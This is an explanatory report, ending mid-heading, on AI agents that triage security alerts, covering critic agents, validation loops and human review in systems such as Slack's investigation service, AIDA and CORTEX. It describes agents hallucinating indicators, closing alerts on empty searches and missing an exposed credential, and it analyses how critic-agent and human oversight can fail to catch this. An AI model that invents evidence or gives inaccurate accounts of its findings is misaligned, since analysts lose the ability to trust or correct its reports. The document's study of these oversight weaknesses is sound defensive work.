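# Human oversight of AI agents in security operations: critic agents, validation loops and the analyst's role

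## What security analysts do and where AI agents enter the work

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. An alert is a message that monitoring software produces when activity on a computer or network matches a rule for suspicious behaviour. Most alerts are harmless, but someone has to investigate them to find out, and the work is repetitive. Since 2023, researchers and security companies have begun to pass parts of it to AI agents. An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps, including calls to outside tools, to reach a goal. Some security teams now run several agents together. One plans the investigation, others search the logs, another checks what they found, and a human analyst reads the result.

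### One alert from detection to closure

On 6 July 2026, a sensor recorded a machine on a large university's network connecting to an outside domain. The domain name was four common words joined by hyphens, followed by trycloudflare.com. This is the default form for a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that lets people reach a computer on a private network from the internet. Tunnels have ordinary uses, but attackers also use them to control machines they have broken into. The connection matched a detection rule, and the alert became a case within six minutes. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the ticket. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in the university's SOC during 14 months of fieldwork. The ticket lists the addresses, the domain and links to published reports, some about BlueAlpha, an attack group that uses such tunnels. It does not identify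 the machine's owner or the reason for the connection.

The ticket goes first to a tier 1 analyst, usually a junior, for alert triage, which means deciding whether an alert is a real threat, a false alarm or a case for deeper investigation. In *‘Give Me Structure’*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) sort the information analysts use for this into four kinds. Analysts look at whether the alert matters to the organisation, whether there are related alerts, how the internal machine has been behaving, and whether there is evidence that an attack took place and succeeded.

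For the tunnel ticket, that means moving through several systems. The analyst looks up the outside address in reputation services, which keep records of abuse, then searches the SIEM (security information and event management system, the central store of an organisation's logs) to find which internal address made the connection. Internal addresses pass from device to device, so the analyst has to check which device held this one at the time, then find the person linked to that device in a register. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before. Banstola and colleagues observed that analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next, and a small fraction of the time on judgement.

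Analysts often decide a case using local knowledge. Students at this university run their own devices, and it is normal for them to set up a tunnel. The university's analysts closed at least 15 tickets with this signature as benign. To close a ticket, the analyst writes a short report, attaches the evidence and files it under their own name.

If tier 1 analysts cannot rule out an attack, they escalate the alert. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division, in which tier 2 investigates incidents and tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for threats. This work can take weeks. In November 2021 an attacker found a misconfigured database at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, connected at 03:42 and began downloading files to the server at 03:44. The attacker then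 used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords. Analysts cut the server off and confirmed that the download was malicious. Six weeks later they restored an image of the server for forensic study. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) reconstructs the episode from the centre's records, which cover 227 successful attacks over 20 years. Most of those attacks (65%) needed more than one analyst, and the investigation afterwards took 53 days on average.

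There is no standard measure of how much effort an alert takes. The economic model in *From Hype to ROI* (2026) assumes 10 minutes for a low-severity alert, 30 for a medium one and 60 for a high one, with half of the time spent on analysis and 30% on documentation. It also assumes that tier 1 does only a tenth of the work on a high-severity alert. These numbers are estimates from experience that senior practitioners reviewed. In the user study for *SherAgent* (2026), an automated investigation system, analysts took 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate a high-severity alert, far less than the model's 60, though the two figures may not cover the same tasks.

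An analyst can mistake a harmless event for an attack (a false positive), which wastes tier 2's time, or mistake an attack for a harmless event (a false negative). *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may receive no further review, so an attack that tier 1 dismisses can continue.

### How an intelligence report differs

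The BlueAlpha reports in the ticket are cyber threat intelligence (CTI), which is assessed information about attackers, their methods and their infrastructure, usually delivered as a report. Unlike triage, which leads to a decision about a particular event, an intelligence report answers a question, such as which groups are attacking universities and how, and may be useful to many organisations for months.

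Triage and intelligence writing also rely on different evidence. A triage analyst can query the organisation's own logs to see whether a machine made a connection. The writer of an intelligence report often relies on open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is information from publicly or commercially available sources such as other companies' reports, news, forum posts and registration records. The writer has to judge whether a source is trustworthy, whether two reports are independent or one copies the other, and how strongly the evidence ties an attack to a group, often without a log that could settle the matter.

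Each of the two kinds of work supplies information to the other. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that in the 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training body, incident response was the most common use of cyber threat intelligence (CTI), at 68% of respondents, followed by threat hunting at 61%. An error in an intelligence report can therefore lead to a wrong verdict on an alert later.

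### Why teams want automation, and how to score it

The supercomputing centre's SOC had nine members. Yang and colleagues found that its network monitoring tool alone produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day from 2018 to 2022. Only 0.01% of these alerts related to a successful attack. At least 27% recorded failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers, in which the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. These figures come from one unusually open research network, and from 2020 a router handled some alerts automatically. Better sorting of network alerts could not have exposed every successful attack in that period, because 4 of the 11 could not be detected from those alerts.

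Analysts face so many false alarms partly because harmless events far outnumber attacks. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches every attack and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless events will still raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. Analysts are also under pressure to respond quickly, since the attacker in the database case needed only two minutes to get from connection to download. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, cites the 2025 SANS survey, in which two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep pace with their alerts. A year later, according to Crowley, 79% of the 444 respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow.

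Researchers use precision and recall to score systems that sort alerts. For example, a system might receive 100 alerts, 10 of which come from real attacks. If it escalates 12 alerts and 8 of those are attacks, its precision is about 67% (8 of 12) and its recall is 80% (8 of 10).

- Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks: 8/12, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of real attacks that the system escalated: 8/10, or 0.80.
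- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 0.73. It is low if either of them is low.

Accuracy is misleading when attacks are rare. This system decided 94 of the 100 alerts correctly, but a system that closed every alert unread would get 90 right and catch no attacks. F1 also has a weakness, because a missed attack lowers it as much as a needless escalation does, and a SOC does not weigh those errors equally. Ndichu and colleagues give a miss rate below 2% as the typical tolerance for filters in production. The system in the example missed a fifth of the attacks, which is far too many by that standard.

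### How an agent works

SOCs automated some of their work long before language models. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes the playbooks that response software runs, which are predefined workflows with conditional logic. A playbook for the tunnel alert might look up the outside address, block it if a reputation service lists it as malicious, and otherwise open a ticket. Playbooks are easy to audit because the same input produces the same steps. But the author has to foresee every branch, so a playbook works badly against an attack the author did not imagine.

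An agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, contrast it with a bare language model, which takes one prompt and returns one response. The agent's model receives the ticket and a description of the tools it may use, then writes some reasoning and a request, such as a SIEM search for the outside address. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model finds an internal address in the result and requests the device record. This loop repeats until the model writes its report or runs out of time.

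The Companion, the university's assistant, can call only a fixed set of read-only functions, so a failed run wastes an investigation but leaves the SOC's systems unchanged.

An agent that chooses its own next step can also compound its mistakes. Vinay (2025), in *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity*, describes how a wrong early hypothesis leads to a poorly aimed query, whose misleading result then strengthens the hypothesis. Tsegai and colleagues saw a version of this in tests, where agents often took an empty search result as a reason to close an alert, though it may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place.

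### Planning agents, tool-use agents and critics

One response is to divide the work among several agents. A planning agent sets the questions, directs the others and decides when the work is finished. Tool-use agents query logs, databases or scanners and report what they find. A critic agent checks other agents' findings against their evidence before anyone uses them. In a validation loop, work the critic objects to is corrected and checked again.

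Real systems divide the roles in slightly different ways. AIDA, which Tsegai and colleagues built for triage, has four agents. The Strategist plans and the Executor runs the searches. Once the Strategist has enough evidence or has reached its search limit, it must commit to a written verdict. The Adversary then looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for gaps in what the others collected. A Judge decides between the Strategist and the Adversary or orders another round, and it requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it.

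The Adversary works in a separate context, so it does not read the Strategist's ongoing reasoning. A critic that reads the same text as the agent it checks can easily repeat that agent's assumptions. Vinay adds that an error spreads faster through a group of agents once a second agent has approved it.

On 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario, AIDA reached an F1 score of 0.958, compared with 0.371 to 0.744 for five common agent designs that used the same model. It also sent more alerts to analysts, 18.4% compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs. The test was narrow because two web-server rules had produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts.

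### Where a person can check

A human in the loop must approve an output or action before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the system proceed by itself and can intervene. Mohsin and colleagues, among others, propose levels of autonomy so that a SOC can choose the arrangement according to the task's risk. In practice, a person can step in at four points.

An analyst can approve or refuse an agent's action before it is carried out. This matters most where a mistake does immediate harm, such as when an agent proposes to disconnect a hospital's server. The analyst can also follow the agent's steps during the investigation and redirect them. The Companion shows every tool call and raw response as it runs, and analysts can add context that isn't in any database.

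Once the report is drafted, the analyst can compare its claims with the evidence and then correct, accept or reject it. This check comes late, and its value depends on whether the analyst can trace a claim to its source without repeating the whole search. An auditor can later reopen a sample of closed cases. When agents close alerts by themselves, nobody has read those cases before, so the audit may be a person's first chance to discover a missed attack. The auditor needs records of what each agent searched and found. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that the field has built agents that can act but not yet agents whose behaviour people can audit.

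### An error, and a reviewer who does not notice it

Human review fails when a report contains an error and the reviewer does not notice it. The error may be an omission, a bad inference or a hallucination, which is a statement by a language model that its evidence does not support. Banstola and colleagues found one hallucination in the 108 tickets they examined. On an alert about a tunnel domain, the Companion named a subdomain as suspicious. The name fitted the pattern but appeared neither in the alert nor in any tool result, and in the draft it looked like an indicator from a real lookup. The analyst caught the error only by asking where the subdomain had come from.

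Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it did not flag. An analyst who had copied the invented subdomain into the closing report would have shown the first kind. An analyst who overlooks a compromised machine because the draft left it out shows the second. Even diligent, knowledgeable analysts can show this bias, because a tool that is usually right gives a busy person good reason to stop checking. In Crowley's judgement, an analyst who trusts a bad tool is a greater danger to the SOC than the tool itself, but the survey has no figures on how often analysts miss an AI's errors.

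## Slack's investigation service: a director, four experts and a critic

Slack, the workplace messaging company, runs a service in which AI agents investigate security alerts and a critic agent scores their findings before the report reaches a person. Dominic Marks, a software engineer there, described it in two Slack articles, *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* (December 2025) and *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* (April 2026). The public evidence about the service comes from the team that built it. Trade-press coverage, such as InfoQ's *How Slack Manages Context in Long-Running Multi-agent Systems* (2026), repeats the account and includes no independent tests.

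### From one prompt to a chain of small tasks

Slack's security engineers collect billions of events a day, and their main duty on call is to review the resulting alerts. At the end of May 2025, their prototype was little more than a 300-word prompt. It assigned a model the role of security analyst, listed the available data sources and possible verdicts, set out the steps of an investigation and required a report. A small server gave the model access to some of the company's data through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to tools. The engineers ran the prototype in a command-line program meant for coding agents.

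Sometimes the model cross-referenced several data sources and produced an excellent report, but at other times it jumped to a convenient conclusion without checking how it had reached it. The engineers rewrote the prompt to stress that it should question its assumptions, verify data from more than one source and use every source it had. This helped a little, but Slack concluded that prompts are only guidelines and cannot give fine control over an investigation.

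The engineers then broke the investigation into a series of separate calls to a model. Each call has one purpose and a fixed output format, and ordinary software passes the result of one call to the next. A JSON schema defines the format by listing the fields an answer must contain and the type of data in each. The model had followed the prompt's instruction to "question your evidence" only some of the time. The engineers made this a separate task, and the behaviour became much more predictable. However, a model can fail to produce a complicated format, and an answer in the right format can still be a hallucination.

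Slack's engineers took the idea of giving the calls different characters partly from two research papers. ZenML, a software vendor, identifies them in its summary, *AI Agent System for Automated Security Investigation and Alert Triage*, as *Meta-Prompting* and *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*. In both papers, a single model call plays several characters. The engineers wanted more control, so they gave each character its own calls, with its own instructions, tools and model. They also borrowed from tabletop exercises, in which security staff talk through an imaginary incident.

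### One round of an investigation

The service's planning agent is the Director. Its tool-use agents are four experts, each with its own data sources:

- Access covers logins, permissions and the services at the edge of the network.
- Cloud covers servers, the software that manages them, and networking.
- Code covers source code and configuration.
- Threat covers intelligence about attackers.

The line-up may have changed since December 2025, because the examples Slack published in April include an endpoint expert, which examines activity on individual machines.

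A round begins when the Director writes a question, which becomes the experts' prompt. In a case about an unusual login, for example, the Director might ask whether the user connected to the company's private network before or after the suspicious activity. The experts search their data and return findings, each citing the tool calls that support it. The Critic reads all the findings in a single pass to see where experts agree or contradict each other. It scores each finding's credibility, then assembles a timeline of the incident from the credible ones. The Director reads the result and decides what to do next.

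That decision can move the investigation into a new phase. Every case starts with discovery, in which the Director sends its questions to the whole team so that every available data source is examined. Once it is clear which experts have relevant findings, the Director can move to the trace phase and question one expert at a time. The engineers can give agents in this phase a different model or a larger budget. In the conclude phase, the Director writes the final report. Between phases, the Director decides whether to advance in a separate task, whose prompt includes advice on when to do so. The number of rounds is unlimited, so the investigation continues until the Director ends it. AIDA's Strategist, by comparison, must commit to a verdict once it reaches its search limit.

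Language models retain nothing between calls, so the software has to send them the relevant information each time. Software usually resends the whole conversation, but that does not work well in Slack's service, because an investigation can take hundreds of calls and generate megabytes of output. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and its answers can get worse even before the text reaches that limit.

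The service passes only the Director's journal, the Critic's latest review and the Critic's timeline from one agent's run to the next, and none of the conversation itself. The journal consists of short notes, which the Director labels as decisions, observations, findings, questions, actions or hypotheses. The software adds the phase, round and time to each note. The engineers would want a similar arrangement even if models could read unlimited text, because a long history can make an agent slower to respond to new information. Slack also warns that agents that share too much are prone to confirmation bias, yet every agent receives the Director's full journal, including its working theories.

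The agents also run on different models, an arrangement Slack calls a knowledge pyramid. The experts use low-cost models and read the most, since their searches return large amounts of raw data. The Critic uses a medium-cost model to read their findings and look up the evidence behind them. The Director uses a high-cost model and gets a condensed timeline. This saves money because the most expensive model reads the least, but it also means that the stronger models can judge only what the cheapest models' searches returned.

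### How the Critic checks a finding

Even with strict instructions, some of the experts' findings may be inventions or gross misreadings of the data. A critic that saw only the findings could judge whether they sounded reasonable, and a good hallucination does sound reasonable. The engineers therefore gave the Critic a summary of the findings and four tools for looking behind them:

- `get_tool_call` shows the search an expert ran and the exact parameters it used.
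- `get_tool_result` shows the data the expert got back.
- `get_toolset_info` shows which tools a particular expert had.
- `list_toolsets` shows the tools of all the experts.

The Critic can also read each tool's documentation. If an expert reports that a user never logged in from a certain address, the Critic can open the search and check whether it covered the right user and dates. It can use the documentation to check whether the expert filled in the correct field. It may also find that the expert had no access to login records, in which case the Director asked the wrong agent.

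The Critic's four tools let it examine work that an expert has already done, but not search the logs. If it finds a bad search, it can give the finding a low score, but the Director has to ask for a better search in the next round.

The Critic scores each finding from 0 to 1 on a scale with five levels. Slack has published how 170,000 findings were distributed across them:

| Score | Label | Criterion | Share of findings |
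|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | Trustworthy | Several sources support it and nothing contradicts it | 37.7% |
| 0.7–0.89 | Highly plausible | One source corroborates it | 25.4% |
| 0.5–0.69 | Plausible | The evidence is mixed | 11.1% |
| 0.3–0.49 | Speculative | The evidence is poor | 10.4% |
| 0–0.29 | Misguided | The expert gave no evidence or misread it | 15.4% |

The two lowest levels add up to 25.8%, or about 44,000 findings that the Critic considered less than plausible.

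### What the 25.8% means

The figure shows that the Critic does not approve everything it receives, and roughly how much of the experts' work the service discounts. It is not an error rate, because the Critic assigned the scores itself and Slack has not published a comparison with findings that people had checked. The lowest level also combines findings where an expert misread a log with findings where it cited no evidence but may still have been right.

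A short calculation shows how little the figure reveals about errors. Let *p* be the share of all findings that are really wrong. Let *s* be the share of wrong findings that the Critic scores below 0.5, and *r* the share of correct findings that it also scores below 0.5. Then:

*s* × *p* + *r* × (1 − *p*) = 0.258, which gives *p* = (0.258 − *r*) / (*s* − *r*)

The values of *s* and *r* here are invented, because nobody outside Slack knows the real ones. If the Critic marks down 90% of wrong findings and 10% of correct ones, about 20% of all findings are wrong, and about 3% of those that pass are wrong. If it marks down only 50% of wrong findings and 5% of correct ones, about 46% of all findings are wrong, and about 31% of those that pass are wrong. Both critics would mark down 25.8% of all findings, but an analyst could rely on most of what the first one passed and would have to recheck everything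 the second one passed.

To tell these cases apart, analysts would have to grade a sample of findings from every level without seeing the Critic's scores. ZenML's *Managing Context in Long-Run Agentic Security Investigation Systems* points out that only human evaluation could establish how often the Critic is right. sysdesign-wiki's *Slack — Managing context in long-run agentic applications* (2026), an anonymous summary, lists the Critic's rate of agreement with human auditors among the figures Slack has not disclosed. The number of investigations is also missing, so the low scores may be spread evenly across runs or come from a few that went badly.

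The percentages also leave out anything the experts failed to report. If an expert overlooks a stolen password, the Critic has no finding about it to score, so an investigation could miss the attack even if all its findings were trustworthy.

### Building the timeline

After the review, the Critic constructs the most plausible timeline of the incident from the latest review, the previous timeline and the Director's journal. It has no tools for this task and works only with the text in its prompt. The engineers reason that a narrower job leaves the model more capacity to think about the incident.

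The Critic follows four rules. It includes only events with credible citations, and it removes duplicates when two experts report the same event. When times conflict, it uses the one with stronger evidence, such as the time in a log entry over a time that an expert inferred. It puts the events in chronological order using the best evidence available. Slack does not give the minimum score a finding needs to be included.

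The Critic also reports up to three gaps in the investigation, so that the Director concentrates on the most important ones. A gap may be missing evidence that would strengthen a conclusion, an unexplained period, or an event that does not fit the story. If the Critic ranks the gaps badly, the Director may never ask about one that would have exposed an attacker.

The timeline as a whole also gets a score, with the same number bands as findings but different criteria. A high score requires strong corroboration across sources, consistent times and no significant gaps. A low score means the evidence is poor or the story is contradictory.

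### A false alarm about a kernel module

Slack published edited extracts from one investigation of a harmless event. Attackers can hide on a machine by using a kernel module, which is code loaded into the core of the operating system. A detection rule therefore raised an alert when someone appeared to have loaded one on a development workstation.

In fact, a developer had installed a software package. The installation ran scripts to rebuild the files the machine needs to start up, and one script had "kmod" in its file path. The program that handles kernel modules is also called kmod. The rule matched the name in the path, although the script had not loaded anything.

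The alert came at 09:31:26. Less than a minute later, the Director noted in its journal that the command was a package script running with full administrator rights. By 09:34 it had found that the rule had matched a file path, and at 09:35:15 it recorded a preliminary assessment of "false positive". It then listed what it still had to verify: which process had started the script, whether anything had actually loaded a module, and what else had happened in the session. It prepared a targeted question for the endpoint expert.

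The search that followed returned 6,046 events. The Critic scored the main findings between 0.85 and 0.92. One finding, scored 0.88, was that the computer had run `modprobe`, the command that loads modules, but only with options that list a module's dependencies. The Critic gave the timeline 0.83. At 09:40:47 the Director recorded that all four experts agreed on a false positive and moved to conclude. Its last note, less than ten minutes after the alert, recommended changing the detection rule to distinguish these scripts from real module loading.

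The verdict was correct, but the evidence for it was weaker than agreement among four experts would suggest. The Critic reported that a "secondary analyst" had used the wrong field name when looking for the parent process, and had missed the `modprobe` activity because it searched the wrong path. Slack does not identify this analyst. If it was one of the four experts, its agreement added little. The Critic attributed the empty result to the faulty search and said that this reduced confidence in the independent check, whereas the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested often took empty results at face value.

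The other two gaps are the login event for the session and the command that started the installation, neither of which the agents found. The timeline nevertheless states that the developer started the installation. An intruder using the developer's account could have left a very similar record, and the login event might have helped to tell the two apart. An analyst would have to read the list of gaps, not just the score of 0.83, to know that the login event was missing and look for it.

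The scores are also hard to interpret. The Critic gave 0.92 to the finding that a package installation had triggered the scripts. Scores that high are meant for findings with several sources, but the published note refers to one search. Slack may have cut the other sources when it edited the extracts. There is also no published evidence that timelines scored 0.83 are right 83% of the time, and ZenML leaves that question open too.

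A further problem is that the Director wrote "false positive" in the journal before it prepared its targeted question. Every agent reads the journal, so the endpoint expert and the Critic would have known which answer the Director expected. The Director's assessment was not necessarily premature, because the experts may already have answered an earlier round of questions. Still, unlike AIDA's Adversary, Slack's Critic reads the working notes of the agent directing the investigation.

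### A credential the expert missed

In the second published case, the Critic caught an expert's mistake. The original alert concerned a sequence of commands that can indicate a break-in. The agents traced the commands back through the chain of processes that had started them and established that the commands belonged to a legitimate monitoring job, so the alert itself was harmless.

However, a process further up the chain had a credential (a password, key or similar secret that gives access to a system) written in its command line. This is risky because other users of the machine may be able to read it, and monitoring software may copy it into logs. The expert had judged the credential handling secure and did not mention an exposure in its findings. The Critic noticed the credential while reviewing the expert's work.

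The Director then turned the investigation to the new problem. Its report had the verdict "escalate" and described both the exposed credential and the expert's failure to recognise it. Slack's staff referred the exposure to the team that owned the service.

The Critic found this because it had access to the evidence the expert had used and interpreted it differently. A check that only compared the expert's statements with each other would have missed it. An analyst or an automated playbook that looked only at the original commands could have correctly closed the alert and left the credential where it was.

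Slack reports that its agents have found problems unprompted many times, including weak access policies and problematic code, but gives no count. One success also cannot show how often the Critic misses a similar mistake. When both the expert and the Critic overlook a credential, the report omits it, and the engineers have no particular reason to look for it.

### Slack's own doubts about the Critic

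The Critic is also a language model, and Slack acknowledges that the Critic's review could give false assurance. The engineers have taken three measures to guard against this.

The first is to use a stronger model for the Critic. This is affordable because the Critic reads only the submitted findings and the evidence it chooses to open, rather than an expert's entire run. Slack argues that stronger models hallucinate less often and handle nuances in the evidence better. sysdesign-wiki traces the claim about hallucination to a single paper from November 2024, which predates Slack's prototype. Even if the claim holds for current models, a model that makes fewer mistakes will not necessarily catch another model's mistakes, and Slack has published no experiment on that. Slack has not named its models either, so readers cannot tell whether the experts and the Critic are likely to share weaknesses.

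The second measure is to keep the Critic's instructions narrow. Models are more likely to hallucinate when they get large, open-ended questions, so the Critic has to judge only the submitted findings. In the credential case, however, the Critic's most valuable contribution was something the expert had not submitted. A Critic that follows the narrow instruction strictly might hallucinate less but also miss things like this. Slack does not say whether the instruction was already in place at the time.

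The third measure is the timeline. A finding must fit the rest of the evidence to stay in, so a hallucination survives only if it fits better than any competing real observation. This should work against inventions that contradict the logs, but it offers less protection when there is no competing observation. For example, the subdomain that the university's Companion made up followed the usual naming pattern and contradicted nothing. Slack's Critic would be more likely to catch such a name during the review, when it can open the tool result and see that the name is not there, than while building the timeline, when it has no tools.

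A preference for coherent stories can also remove true findings. Attackers often try to look like ordinary users, so the first sign of an attack may be one event that does not fit an otherwise innocent story. The Critic can report such an event as a gap if it ranks among the top three. The previous timeline is also an input to the new one, so a mistake from an early round can become part of the story that later findings have to match.

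### What staff do

Slack's detection tools can start an investigation automatically, or staff can start one by hand. Staff use a web dashboard to watch the agents in real time, open the details of any model call and read or share past investigations. The final report is interactive and shows how the agents collected, interpreted and judged the evidence. According to Slack, on-call engineers are moving from gathering evidence to supervising the agents that gather it.

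The engineers are on the loop during an investigation and act on the report when it is ready. They passed the exposed credential to the team responsible, and it would be up to the engineers to change the detection rule that had raised the false alarm. Neither article describes an agent that disables an account or disconnects a machine, so a wrong report does not by itself disrupt anyone's work. It can still do harm if staff believe it and ignore an attack.

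The Critic's scores are meant to help staff see quickly which conclusions need scrutiny. This is useful when time is short, but it draws attention to low-scoring findings. A wrong finding with a score of 0.95 is more dangerous than one with a score of 0.4, because it goes into the timeline and a busy reviewer is likely to skip it. Staff could get some idea of how often high-scoring findings are wrong by checking the evidence behind a few of them in each batch of reports.

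Slack has not said whether someone reads every report or only those marked for escalation, or how often staff overrule the agents. According to sysdesign-wiki, it is also unknown whether staff can correct the journal or the timeline during an investigation.

In its December 2025 article, Slack promised to address some of these questions by covering three further topics: how the agents stay aligned during an investigation, how they communicate through artifacts (stored pieces of evidence, such as tool calls, that findings cite), and how people and agents work together. In its April 2026 article, Slack covered the first topic and said that the article on artifacts would be next. In August 2026 Slack still listed only these two articles. A later list, which has *Shipyard*, an article about Slack's server platform, at the top, includes new articles on software testing and data systems but none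 on artifacts or on how staff work with the agents.

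## CORTEX: alert triage divided among specialised agents

Slack has not published a comparison of its agents with a single agent, or of their verdicts with analysts' verdicts. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) reports both comparisons for a triage system developed by researchers at George Mason University and the company Fluency Security. The system collects evidence about an alert and decides whether it is actionable, meaning that the SOC should escalate it to an incident. It has no critic agent, and Wei and colleagues mention cross-checking by a trained critic only as future work.

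### Four stages and ten playbooks

An alert passes through four stages, each with its own agent or group of agents:

- The Orchestrator runs the process and hands work from one stage to the next.
- The Behavior Analysis Agent matches the alert to one or more workflows. A workflow is a short playbook for one type of alert, such as a new user account or a risky login.
- The Evidence Acquisition Agents, one for each workflow, query the organisation's systems.
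- The Reasoning & Coordination Agent compares the evidence with a written policy, decides the verdict and writes the report.

The agents share a small set of tools. `getUserRecord` and `getAssetRecord` look up a person or a machine, `searchBehaviorEvents` and `searchBehaviorSummaries` search the logs, and `runStructuredQuery` runs a prepared report, such as a user's recent logins. `updateIncidentRecord` writes the status of the case. Of the ten published workflow prompts, eight mention only one tool and two mention none.

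The agents exchange JSON messages, and the software starts a new session for every alert, so nothing carries over from earlier cases. Slack's Director decides what to ask as the investigation develops, but in CORTEX the playbook specifies most of the questions in advance, and often the verdict too. For example, the SharePoint workflow escalates a file alert if its risk score is above 1,000, and the workflow for alerts from the security vendor Coro escalates all of them.

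If any workflow calls for escalation, CORTEX classes the whole alert as actionable. Wei and colleagues call this policy conservative, but some of the underlying rules are not. The PowerShell workflow escalates malicious code only if the user is an administrator, so an attacker could run the same code from an ordinary account without triggering escalation. CORTEX also classes alerts with insufficient evidence as non-actionable, whereas AIDA's Judge can close an alert only if there is a reason to do so.

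The published prompts make it hard to tell how separate the agents are. Each workflow is a single prompt for one model, gpt-5-mini, that names the Evidence Acquisition Agent for some steps and the Reasoning & Coordination Agent for others. Slack's engineers had moved away from having one model call take on several roles.

### Two logins, thirty minutes apart

One of the five worked examples concerns a user who logged in from London and then from New York. The Behavior Analysis Agent matches the alert to a rule about multiple internet providers and sends it to the impossible-travel workflow. The Evidence Acquisition Agent runs the prepared query for recent logins, which returns one from London at 10:15 through BT and one from New York at 10:45 through Verizon.

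The Reasoning & Coordination Agent calculates that the user would have had to travel about 5,500 km in 30 minutes. It concludes that this is impossible travel, which is always actionable under the policy.

Under the workflow, the agent should also consider innocent explanations, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user in London appear to be in New York. The published trace shows no such check, and the workflow's only tool returns the locations and providers of logins. An analyst would probably want to ask the user or check VPN records before treating the account as stolen. Wei and colleagues do not report what actually happened.

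The final report for this workflow has a true-or-false field for impossible travel, an explanation, a verdict and a summary. The evidence appears only as prose in the explanation. The software logs every tool call, but the report format has no field that points to a particular call, so a reviewer has to search the log for the matching query. The Office 365 login workflow is easier to check because its report includes the raw rows the query returned. Slack's experts, by comparison, cite the tool call behind each finding.

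### The test and its results

The dataset contains several thousand investigations from companies' SOCs, covering more than ten scenarios. Each record includes the alert, the analyst's steps and queries, and the final decision. Each alert is labelled actionable or non-actionable, and non-actionable alerts have four subclasses: suspicious but expected behaviour, a flawed detection rule, a data error, or insufficient evidence. Wei and colleagues do not report the size of the test set, who assigned the labels, or how often two analysts agreed.

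The CORTEX paper compares the system with two single agents. One reads the alert and answers without tools. The other can use the same tools as CORTEX, with the same limits on tool calls and turns. The paper does not name the model behind these baselines.

| Measure | One agent, no tools | One agent with tools | CORTEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, actionable alerts | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| F1, non-actionable alerts | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
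| F1, non-actionable subclasses | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| False-positive rate | 29.8% | 24.9% | 14.2% |
| Tokens per alert | 2,100 | 4,152 | 23,600 |
| Tool calls per alert | 0 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Median time per alert | 28 s | 44.6 s | 152.4 s |

CORTEX did better on every measure of quality, but took 3.4 times as long as the agent with tools and used 5.7 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for). Its median time was still within the researchers' target of about three minutes. The researchers give no cost in dollars. For comparison, AIDA used 33,942 tokens per alert on GPT-4.1, which cost Tsegai and colleagues about $0.11, and their simplest single agent used 5,075 tokens, which cost $0.016.

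### What the false-positive rate counts

Ndichu and colleagues define the false-positive rate in the usual way, as the share of harmless alerts that are wrongly escalated. Wei and colleagues describe theirs as computed on "non-actionable predictions" that disagree with the correct label. Taken literally, that would be the share of closed alerts that the system should have escalated, which measures missed incidents.

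The published F1 scores make it possible to test the two readings. Let *TP* be the share of all test alerts that a system correctly escalated, *TN* the share it correctly closed, and *E* the share it got wrong. Then:

F1 for actionable alerts = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *E*)

F1 for non-actionable alerts = 2*TN* / (2*TN* + *E*)

*TP* + *TN* + *E* = 1

For CORTEX, this gives *TP* = 30.3%, *TN* = 52.6% and *E* = 17.1%. The false-positive rate then splits *E* into needless escalations and misses, which gives the share of test alerts that were actionable. That share should be the same for all three systems if they were tested on the same alerts.

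With harmless alerts as the denominator, the share is 38.6%, 38.8% and 38.7% for the three systems. With closed alerts as the denominator, it is 43.3%, 41.9% and 39.0%, and rounding cannot explain the differences. The results therefore fit the usual definition rather than the literal one. They would also fit if the rate were the share of actionable alerts that the system closed, but it would be odd to call that a false-positive rate.

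On the usual definition of the false positive rate, the single agent without tools would escalate 298 of every 1,000 harmless alerts, the single agent with tools 249, and CORTEX 142. Analysts using CORTEX would investigate 107 fewer harmless alerts than those using the single agent with tools.

Wei and colleagues list recall among their measures but do not report it. By the same calculation, recall is about 78% for CORTEX and 69% for the agent with tools. At that recall, CORTEX would close roughly 220 of every 1,000 actionable alerts. If the published rate is really a miss rate, CORTEX would still close 142.

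A working SOC would also have a much smaller proportion of actionable alerts than this test did. If only 10 of every 1,000 alerts were actionable and CORTEX made errors at the same rates, it would escalate about 148 alerts, of which only 8 would be actionable.

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer counts for an agent at Amazon Web Services that investigates incidents in cloud systems. The agent missed 14 of 475 simulated attacks and wrongly raised 85 of 319 harmless cases, or about 266 per 1,000. Five security engineers labelled the cases, with a second engineer reviewing each one, and they agreed on 94.2% of the triage decisions. The agent had more false alarms than CORTEX but far fewer misses. However, the tests used different alerts, and the harmless cases in *SIR-Bench* were designed to look suspicious, so the figures do not show which system is better.

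### What caused the gain

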